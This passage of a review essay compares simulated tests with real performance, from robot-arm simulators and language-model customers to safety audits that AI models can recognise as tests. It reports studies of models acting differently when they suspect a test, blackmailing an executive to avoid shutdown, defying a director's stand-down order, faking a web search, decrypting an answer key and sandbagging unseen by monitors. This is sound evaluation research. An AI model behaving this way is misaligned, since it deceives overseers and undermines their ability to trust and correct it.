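The improvement to 0.875 came from fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Human operators steered the simulated arm through each task a few times, and the policies learned from the recordings before taking the simulated test. Fine-tuning did not always raise scores; the π policies did worse at stacking cubes afterwards. But the policies' ranking in simulation came closer to their ranking in reality, presumably because the untuned scores partly measured how well each policy coped with the simulator's odd graphics. Taylor and colleagues suspected a similar effect in pilots who failed their first check in an unfamiliar device.

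Fine-tuning the policies on five demonstrations per task helped the simulator reproduce their real weaknesses, and ten demonstrations helped most. With twenty, the simulator was less accurate than with no fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorise fixed movements and pay less attention to changes such as a reworded instruction. The pilots who learned where the gust would come had the same problem.

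The 0.875 is probably somewhat too high, because the same real runs were used both to identify the best amount of practice and to measure the improvement. Like Koonce's fitted weights, it needs to be checked on fresh data, either from new policies or new real runs.

### Failing in the same ways as in reality

A developer also wants to know what to fix. The researchers therefore calculated how sensitive each policy was to each kind of change:

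sensitivity = (highest success rate − success rate with this change) ÷ (highest success rate − lowest success rate)

The highest and lowest rates are the same policy's own results across the different kinds of change. The change that hurts it least scores 0 and the one that hurts it most scores 1, however good the policy is overall. The averages across policies were:

| | Vision | Layout | Language | Unseen objects |
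| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real arm | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on layout and neglected unseen objects, which caused the most trouble in reality. REALM pointed to the right priority and also ranked the policies most accurately. The researchers conclude that a reliable simulator should make policies fail as they do in the real world.

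This aim is sensible, and close to what Kozlowski and DeShon meant by starting from the processes behind good performance, but the evidence is weak. There were only three simulators, which would rank in the same order on two unrelated measures one time in six by chance. The rankings and the sensitivities also come from the same success rates, so some agreement between them is unsurprising.

A change to REALM's layout test illustrates the principle better than the statistics do. The original test moved only the clutter around the object to be grasped, so a policy could pass by repeating a memorised movement. The researchers then moved the object itself, so the policy had to find it. The new scenes look no more realistic, but they require a skill that the real task also requires.

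The researchers also conclude that visual and physical realism largely determine how well a simulator predicts real performance. To support this, they replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hotdog. Success rates changed but the ranking of the policies did not, which suggests that small mismatches between objects did not cause the differences between simulators. But this was only one task, and the three simulators differ in graphics, physics and much else. Testing whether better graphics improve prediction would require changing only the graphics, as Koonce changed only the motion.

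### Why builders report higher correlations

Builders of individual simulators report much better results:

- Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, describe a system that turns a video of a real scene into a simulated one. Across seven tasks, simulated and real results had an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018.
- Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, use no physics engine at all. A video model looks at the policy's last movement and generates what the robot's cameras would show next. Its ranking of eight policies had a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with a leaderboard of real-robot tests, and the Pearson correlation was 0.989.
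- Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, report a Pearson correlation of 0.969 across 22 combinations of robot and task.

These figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues trained a separate version of one policy for nearly every task and correlated the scores across tasks. Their result shows that tasks that are hard in reality are also hard in the simulator, but not whether simulator scores indicate which of two policies is better. Suppose one policy scores 90, 50 and 20 on three tasks in reality, another scores 85, 45 and 15, and the simulator swaps their scores. The correlation across tasks is 1 for each policy, but the worse policy scores higher in the simulator on every task.

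The Genie Sim results are better evidence of absolute validity, which most robot studies neglect. No simulated score was more than 0.11 from the real one on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average difference was 0.04. Yang and colleagues also measured properties such as friction in the real robots' joints and adjusted the simulator to match. Among the 14 combinations scored both before and after, the adjustment brought eight simulated scores closer to the real ones, left five unchanged and made one worse. The average error fell from 0.055 to 0.044, a modest improvement for so much added physical fidelity, though the error was already small.

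The SimFoundry average includes three harder tasks on which the researchers compared only three policies. With three policies, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores will correlate above 0.9 about one time in seven. Seven such results together are more convincing than one, but small samples make high correlations easy to get.

The RoboWorld result is harder to dismiss. It covers eight policies and 4,186 simulated runs, or about 520 per policy, across many scenes and tasks. Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation rose as they added trials, as the attenuation formula predicts. Video models make mistakes, such as letting an object vanish from the gripper, and a pass-or-fail score would count these against the policy. The researchers therefore had a language model check the wrist camera view for glitches and rate progress from 0 to 5 using the fixed cameras. This let a policy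 keep credit for progress made before a glitch.

Simulators tend to do worse when tested by people other than their builders. Ranawaka and colleagues ran their policies in a rival simulator, PolaRiS, and got a correlation more than 0.59 lower than in their own. PolaRiS works better after policies have had a little training in it, but Ranawaka and colleagues gave the policies none in either simulator. Their comparison fairly tests which simulator works better without preparation, but not which works better when used as intended. Builders know how to set up their own simulator and may keep adjusting it until it matches the real results they have, while outsiders may use it badly. A buyer should therefore put most weight on tests by people who built none of the simulators, using policies that were unavailable when the simulators were designed.

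### Language models that play the customer

Testing a software agent that serves customers requires someone to play the customer, and hiring people for every test is slow. Developers therefore use language models, called user simulators, to play this role. In τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, the simulator receives written instructions, such as to return an air purifier, and chats with the agent. The agent can look up and change orders or flight bookings, and at the end a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

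In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people, who followed the same instructions for the same 165 tasks and dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also compare the human groups with one another.

Each of the 31 user simulators received a score from 0 to 100, the average of six parts. Four parts compare the customers' behaviour: their style, how much information they give and when, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. The fifth compares their ratings of the agent, and the sixth compares how often the agent succeeds. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

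The customers simulated by GPT-4o were unrealistically helpful. Only 1 percent of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent contained a polite phrase, compared with 15 percent of people's. In the air purifier task, the person typed only a name and postcode, could not identify the order, and needed eight turns, while the simulator answered in full sentences and finished in three. Such polite, complete messages may also help an agent notice that it is being tested.

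What a tester most needs from a user simulator is that agents succeed or fail with it as they would with people. Zhou and colleagues measured this by grouping the tasks by difficulty and averaging the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers in each group. Simulators that resembled people more did not always do better on this measure:

| Customer | Similarity index | Average gap in success rate |
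| --- | --- | --- |
| Other groups of people | 92.7 | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 points |
| HumanLike-7B | 59.8 | 22.0 points |

Despite its politeness, GPT-4o came almost as close to one group of people as a second group of people did. A customer's manners matter only if they change what the agent has to do. GPT-5.1 scored higher on the index but was much further off. The index combines likeness with prediction, so a tester should look at the two separately.

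It is also hard to make a simulator more human by instructing it to be. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after mistakes. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, but it expressed too much uncertainty and showed no more emotion. On the 50 tasks they tried, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

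### Do simulated customers make agents look better or worse?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that user simulators create an "easy mode". The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable one, but worse with models specially trained to imitate users. The researchers attribute the worse results to these models' trouble following complicated instructions, and some of the models introduced themselves as the customer service agent.

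Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) reached a more complicated answer in *Lost in Simulation*, which used participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first showed that the choice of simulator can change an agent's success rate by about nine percentage points. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did.

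For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran every retail task five times with a simulated customer and chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. With American participants, the agent succeeded on 30.8 percent of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and on 39.0 percent of attempts at the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent. The researchers conclude that simulated users make agents look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

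Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks comes from selecting tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs. An agent with a true success rate of 20 percent on a task will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. If all true success rates were equally common, tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average true rate of about 14 percent. Rerunning the same simulator would then also have shown an apparent improvement, roughly half as large as the one with people. This selection effect cannot explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent, because chance would hardly have changed the success rate on those tasks. But each level contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of any gap.

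The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Across the 18 tasks, the success rate was 50 percent in simulation, by design, and 45.2 percent with Americans. The simulation overstated success slightly, and Zhou and colleagues also found an overstatement. The evidence that simulators understate success on hard tasks is weaker than the evidence that they overstate it on average.

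Several other differences could explain why the sizes do not match. The studies used different agents, and Seshadri and colleagues used only retail tasks. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model check each human conversation and discarded those in which the participant had played the role badly. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a deployed agent still has to serve customers who misread, forget or give up. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone in 62 percent of the human conversations and 40 percent of the simulated ones. They blamed the agent in 24 percent of the human conversations and 49 percent of the simulated ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping confused customers. The robot developer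 who relied on VLA-Arena's results about layout would make a similar error.

An average also hides differences between customers. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though the second group had only 22 people. For speakers of standard English, the human average almost equals the simulated 50 percent, but the match is misleading, as it was for the four pilots in the training device, because the human and simulated rates at individual difficulty levels still differed by an average of 11.7 points.

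Each of the two studies had people talk to only one agent, so neither can show whether simulated and real customers would lead to the same choice of best agent, which is what matters most to a company choosing between them. The ranking would hold if simulation inflated every agent's score equally. But an agent that is good at drawing information out of terse customers gains nothing from that skill when the simulated customer volunteers everything, so it could rank below a worse agent in simulation. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds.

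### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

People and τ-bench's automatic check often disagreed about the same conversation. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people said the agent had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations the check had marked as failures. They also judged a third of the conversations it had marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes.

The program may still have been right in some of those cases. A customer will be happy to receive a refund that breaks company policy, and may be unhappy when the agent correctly refuses a request. Customers also can't see whether the agent entered the right order number. A company needs both the program, to check whether the agent followed its rules, and the survey, to measure whether customers felt well served. The program's database check is close to useless for predicting complaints, however realistic the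 simulated customer is.

Replacing the survey with a language model does not help much. GPT-5.1 rated the agent far more human-like than people did and reported more willingness to use it again, but was slightly less likely to say the task had succeeded.

### Medical advice from chatbots

The gap between how a system performs alone and how it performs when people use it can be far larger than any of these. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever they liked, usually an internet search. Each person read a doctor-written description of a medical problem and imagined having it at home. They then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected.

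| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current products.

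The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, largely because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary details. People then had to choose among the chatbots' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 conditions per conversation. A third of these suggestions were correct, and people's final choices were hardly more accurate. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

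Neither of the usual tests, exam questions and simulated patients, predicted how well people would do with the chatbots. The chatbots often scored above 80 percent on medical exam questions about conditions that fewer than 20 percent of their users identified. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients did better than people and varied less, and their results were only weakly related to people's across scenarios and chatbots. A likely reason is that a person has to guess which symptoms matter, while a model with the whole case in its instructions can pass on all of them. The simulation therefore mostly left out this part of the task.

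The human participants in this trial were healthy people playing patients. Someone with a real and frightening headache might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse. The people in the τ-bench studies were likewise playing customers, with no real refunds at stake. These experiments measure how far simulated users fall short of people playing a role. How much those people differ from real patients and customers remains unknown.

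### Language models that imitate software

Some developers also use language models to stand in for the software that an agent operates. The agent sends a command and the model makes up the reply, so the developers don't have to build a working copy of, say, a booking system.

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could predict what a command would do in a simulated system. They gave each model the system's current contents, the command and the program code that would carry it out, and asked for the reply and every resulting change to the stored data. The researchers then ran the code to get the right answer.

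The models got the data right at least 99 percent of the time when the command changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it changed something. Letting them reason at length before answering raised the latter range only to 19 to 25 percent. In a larger set of examples, accuracy was 53 to 81 percent for commands that made a single change, 22 to 39 percent for two changes and 1 to 6 percent for five.

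When a command should have made three or more changes, four of the models still gave the agent exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 percent of the cases where they got those changes wrong. This is physical fidelity without functional fidelity, as in the refund sandbox where every button reports success. For example, the agent may read that it has cancelled a booking but find the booking still there when it next looks.

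Other mistakes were visible but unfair to the agent. One command added three wildlife sightings to a database, and three models rejected them for "invalid" latitudes such as 38.75 degrees, which is valid. Another command marked a task as completed, and a model replied that it was already complete, although the data it had been given showed the task in progress. The models seem to have relied on how such software usually behaves rather than on how this software behaved.

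The test is stricter than some uses require. A prediction counts as wrong if any stored value differs, and some of those values were times taken from the computer's clock, which no model could have predicted. A timestamp that is off by a minute would rarely affect an agent. But errors add up over a long task. The best accuracy for a single change was 81 percent per command. At that rate, if errors are independent, only about 35 percent of tasks with five such commands would end with the right data. A test like τ-bench, which scores the agent by the final state of the database, would then fail most agents that had done everything correctly.

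Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model for this job, and it got 45.3 percent right overall, slightly more than the best of the seven, which got 42.3 percent. It was still nearly always wrong on commands that made five or six changes. A developer who has the code can avoid the problem by running it in a sandbox and using a language model to simulate only the customer.

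## AI models that can tell a test from real use

An agent may recognise a sandbox even when it runs a company's own code and gives correct replies. For example, the simulated customer may write too neatly, or every email address may end in "example.com". Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The term does not imply that the model is conscious.

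This ability threatens psychological fidelity, which a test has only if the model decides as it would in deployment (real use after release). One model may leave a confidential file alone because leaking it would harm someone, and another because an examiner is probably watching. Both get the same mark, like the two captains who read out every checklist item in the simulator. Pilots always know when they are in a simulator, but a developer can try to build a test that a model mistakes for real work.

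### What models say and what they can detect

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the simplest measure of test awareness is how often that reasoning mentions a test. This gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Counting mentions in summaries of the reasoning misses even more. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports clear signs of awareness in 5.1 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but in only 2.6 percent of the summaries.

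Researchers can also show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models this way on 746 transcripts. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each closed-source developer's newest model scored higher than its predecessors.

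This second measure is probably close to an upper bound on what a model detects during a test, because the question prompts it to look for clues it might otherwise ignore. The score can still be too low if the question is poorly suited to the model. Li and colleagues found that using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Every model they tested also rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, so the mix of real transcripts can change which model appears most aware.

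A third approach is to examine a model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in six models that separated test questions from real users' messages better than chance. The signal was only weakly correlated with whether a model's written answers showed awareness of being tested, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. This may be partly because at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no such awareness, which left little variation to correlate. The signal may also partly reflect style, since test questions are worded differently from casual chat.

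A model can identify tests when asked far more often than it mentions being tested in its reasoning. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on two groups of tests for scheming and cheating. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2 percent of runs in one group and 26.8 percent in the other. When asked about the transcripts, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9 percent of them as tests.

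A simple model shows why this gap matters. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it does in real use. Then

misconduct in the test = misconduct in real use × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the test shows misconduct in 0.5 percent of runs, the real rate is about 0.7 percent if the model recognises 26.8 percent of tests, and about 45 percent if it recognises 98.9 percent. A developer who knows only these two bounds therefore knows little about the real rate without other evidence on how much recognising a test changes behaviour.

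### Making simulated audits harder to recognise

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests more like real use. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor receives a short instruction about what to test, such as whether the target will sabotage a competitor's work. It then makes up everything else, including the company, the user's messages and the result of every command the target issues. After up to 30 turns, other models read the transcript and score the target's misconduct.

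To measure realism, the researchers showed a fresh copy of the target model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the copy picks the audit transcript. If the copy could not tell audits from real use, the rate would be about 50 percent.

Their first method, critique refinement, improves each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or command result. In each of two rounds, a copy of the target criticises whatever makes each draft look like a test, and the auditor revises it. Copies of the target then compare the drafts in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the auditor uses the winner in the audit.

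The second method runs the target inside a real coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The target receives the same standing instructions, list of tools and automatic reminders as in real use, but the auditor still controls what happens.

| Target | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | Inside a real coding tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
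| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The first two columns of percentages cover 149 audit instructions and the last two cover only 24, so the only statistically significant gains in the coding results are those for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the coding audits, using both methods together worked better than either alone for every target. But all these rates are far below 50 percent, so the models could still usually pick out the audit.

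Sixteen rounds of criticism raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9 to 34 percent, while choosing the best of up to eight uncriticised drafts barely changed it. The auditor can remove the particular flaw that each criticism identifies, but a new draft may repeat it.

The gains from critique refinement may be somewhat inflated, because the same model criticised the drafts, chose between them and judged the final transcript. The auditor may have learned to produce what that judge rates as realistic. But a partly independent check supports the method. Two other models scored how often the target's reasoning mentioned a test, and those scores fell for all four targets, although GPT-5.5's started so low that its drop is less clear. Running the target inside a real coding tool raised the win rate but did not reduce these mentions.

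Ahlqvist and colleagues also acknowledge that their method lets the target model influence its own test. The model could steer the auditor towards easier questions in order to pass. They saw no sign of this, but did not investigate it in depth.

Some audits are recognisable from their subject alone, because few real users give a coding assistant the opportunity to copy itself to another computer. The researchers therefore also had the auditor re-create 50 ordinary coding sessions from their real opening messages, and compared each re-creation with the original. Even with the better of the two methods, the win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20 percent. Audits are therefore recognisable from their invented surroundings even when the task is ordinary.

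### Realism and content changed together

Critique refinement also made audits drift from their intended subject, because the easiest way to make a suspicious scenario realistic is to remove the suspicious part. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose audits' score for keeping to the instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 9 percent of GPT-5.5's comments on drafts mentioned the specific goal of the audit, compared with 49 percent for Opus 4.8. The realism gains persisted among audits that stayed on their subject, so drift does not explain them.

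The more realistic audits' results on conduct are harder to interpret. Average misconduct scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. The audits had become longer and more gradual, with less open pressure and less obvious harm, which gave the models different opportunities to misbehave.

In one ordinary audit, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station and found that the operator had been sending the regulator false figures. It alerted the regulator, and did so again after a director ordered it to stand down. In the refined version, the plant was within its limits, the manager was available and nobody ordered GPT-5.5 to stand down. It raised one authorised alert and left the rest to management. Because the refined version left out the situation that had led GPT-5.5 to alert the regulator, its restraint does not show that it behaves better in a more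 convincing test.

Sonnet 4.6 changed in the other direction. In one audit, it played the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market, and it refused every request when the instructions stated this openly. In the refined version, the instructions read like those of an ordinary online shop and the user wrote like a typical customer. Sonnet 4.6 then produced a ranked list of sellers and didn't object until a turn later. It may have been less suspicious that it was being tested, or the harm may have been harder to spot.

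Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that the changed scores indicate that evaluation awareness affects audits. They may be right, but the content also changed, as it did when employers compared written tests with live exercises. Other studies have the same problem and reach opposite results. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that giving an auditor tools for building realistic workplaces raised a harm score from 82.1 to 85.9. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents in which Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar made the environments more realistic and reduced nudges to misbehave. Measured sabotage fell nearly to zero.

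### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers need to compare runs in which a model faces the same situation but differs in whether it believes the situation is a test. Anthropic did something close to this in its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which placed models in a simulated company. In one scenario, a model read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down and learned of an executive's affair, which it could use for blackmail. The Jerusalem Post reports that models behaved worse in runs where they said the scenario was real than in runs where they said it was a test.

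This comparison is only correlational, because the researchers did not control which belief each run contained. Suppose that half of all runs involve careful reasoning. Of these, 10 percent end in blackmail and 80 percent include a statement that the scenario is a test. For hasty runs, the figures are 60 and 20 percent. Even if the belief itself has no effect, the blackmail rate is then 20 percent among runs that mention a test and 50 percent among the others. Causation could also run the other way, if a model already inclined to refuse then looks for reasons to doubt the scenario.

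*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that models can suspect different kinds of test. A model may think that someone is testing whether it can follow instructions, or whether it will refuse a harmful request. Models refused more often with either suspicion than with none, but a single percentage for awareness doesn't show how often each suspicion occurs. These results are correlational too.

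Experiments that alter awareness directly avoid this problem. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, first located internal activity that accompanied remarks about being tested in three open models. They then edited the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, to strengthen or weaken that activity. Finally, they gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, each in one version that named a real institution and one that named an obviously fake one. The models carried out this share of the realistic versions:

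| Model | Unedited | Less test awareness | More test awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Qwen3 did more harm when the edit suppressed thoughts of being tested, so an ordinary safety test would make it look safer than it is. The other two models did more harm when the edit strengthened those thoughts, perhaps because forging a transcript hurts no one in an exercise. A test they recognised would make them look more dangerous than they are. Without the edit, all three models also forged documents much more readily for "Test University" and similarly named institutions than for real ones.

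The edits may have changed more than awareness. Weakening and strengthening awareness alone should change behaviour in opposite directions, but neither edit lowered Qwen3's rate. On two other sets of harmful requests, Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in how often the models complied, possibly because the language model that judged the answers missed partial refusals. The experiment gives good reason to expect awareness to affect models differently, but its exact figures are less trustworthy.

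Assessors can simply tell a model whether it is in a test, but the wording matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model built to show a particular marker behaviour in tests. A note saying that the conversation was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the behaviour. A note saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, presumably because developers can also test a deployed model.

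In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) applied this approach to two of Anthropic's recent models. The test tempted the models to cheat on a programming task. Adding one sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

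Since nothing else in the task changed, the sentence must have caused the drop. But it may have worked partly by hinting that good behaviour was expected, which is different from changing the model's belief about whether the task was real. The result also comes from a single environment, for which peralice deliberately picked the sentence that seemed most telling. Peralice calls the work very tentative. Even so, it shows that changing how the examiner describes a test can make a current model look about five times as honest.

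### Tests built from deployment records

A developer can reuse real conversations instead of inventing realistic ones. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The model awaiting release wrote the next reply, and graders counted various kinds of misconduct. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model, which provided the criterion that most tests of AI conduct lack.

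The regenerated conversations looked much more like real use than traditional tests did. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from traditional tests. For the regenerated conversations, this rate and two other measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

The method also predicted misconduct fairly well. It got the direction of change right 84 percent of the time for kinds of misconduct whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the method was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the usual test. Across 60 combinations of model and misconduct, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

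That correlation is less impressive than it looks because, like the correlations across robot tasks, it mostly shows that common problems stay common. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model did about as well overall, with the simulation ahead in 11 of 20 categories. The simulation was more useful where something had changed, giving the closer forecast in 8 of 11 such categories. Those changes are what a developer most needs to know about when deciding whether to release a model.

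The simulation's worst forecast concerned a habit that the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations, so any difference from its actual behavior had to come from the software around the model, not from changes in what users asked. Differences in that software accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the software, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

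This is unusually direct evidence that functional fidelity matters for predicting conduct. The same researchers found that they could improve this fidelity. To test coding agents without letting them act on live systems, they had a language model imitate the software's replies. A judge comparing these imitations with real sessions mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model could also consult the original session, run commands in a copy of the code, look up similar past replies and read from live services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give.

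Replaying records has limits that more realism won't remove. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10 percent chance of containing it. Old conversations are also little help in predicting what people will ask of a model with new abilities, and most outsiders cannot obtain them. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

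Outside testers can also continue public records in a direction they choose. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started from 100 real coding sessions that developers had shared. An auditor took over each session partway through and steered it towards a temptation, such as a colleague's password lying in a nearby file. In a sample of 90 audits, the realism win rate was 0.42, close to the 0.43 for the untouched sessions. Audits that the auditor invented from scratch scored 0.29.

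The judge in this study read the whole transcript, including the real part, and the auditor added no more than three exchanges. The near-perfect match may therefore reflect the real beginning more than the invented ending. The 90 audits also came from only ten sessions. Some separate evidence suggests that the endings were convincing, since no model in any of the 900 audits said outright that it was in a test, and only five showed signs of suspecting it.

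Both methods have another weakness, because the model under test has to continue a conversation that another model began. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models can tell their own earlier words from inserted ones more often than chance. Even a real conversation can therefore contain a clue that something is artificial.

### Capability and conduct

Developers report their safety tests in system cards, and recent cards report more awareness of being tested. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal evidence suggested that in 43 percent of audits the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little idea of how, or how much, the choices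 changed. The objection is fair, because the experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem show that even the direction of the change cannot be assumed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, went further, saying that low rates of misconduct in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted in the newsletter Transformer. A year earlier, Apollo had said only that it could not rule out that awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

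Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

One response is to use recognisable tests only to measure capability, meaning what a model can do. This follows the distinction between maximum and typical performance. A model that solves a hard programming problem in an obvious exam can solve such problems, whatever it thought the exam was for. Recognising the exam might even help by encouraging full effort.

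Two exceptions weaken this argument. A model might deliberately underperform, so a low score is poor evidence that it lacks an ability. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, at least when instructed to. A model might also score well by using a different ability from the one the test was meant to measure. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answer key. A high score therefore supports a claim about capability only if someone has checked how the model achieved it.

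Claims about conduct need more evidence, because they concern what a model will choose to do when it thinks the consequences are real. Good behaviour in a test that the model probably recognised is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour is better evidence, because it shows that the model will behave badly in some circumstances, but it may overstate the danger if the model treated the test as a game.

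A test that a model recognises can still support a claim about its conduct, provided the model behaves the same whether or not it takes a situation for a test. Developers could check this by running the same scenario with and without a statement that it is a test, as peralice did, but across many scenarios and several wordings. A large difference would show that the original results cannot be assumed to reflect the model's conduct in real use. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the statement would add no information if the model had already recognised the test. The check is therefore most informative in scenarios that the model usually takes for real, such as those built from deployment records.

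## Sandbox results compared with the work of deployed agents

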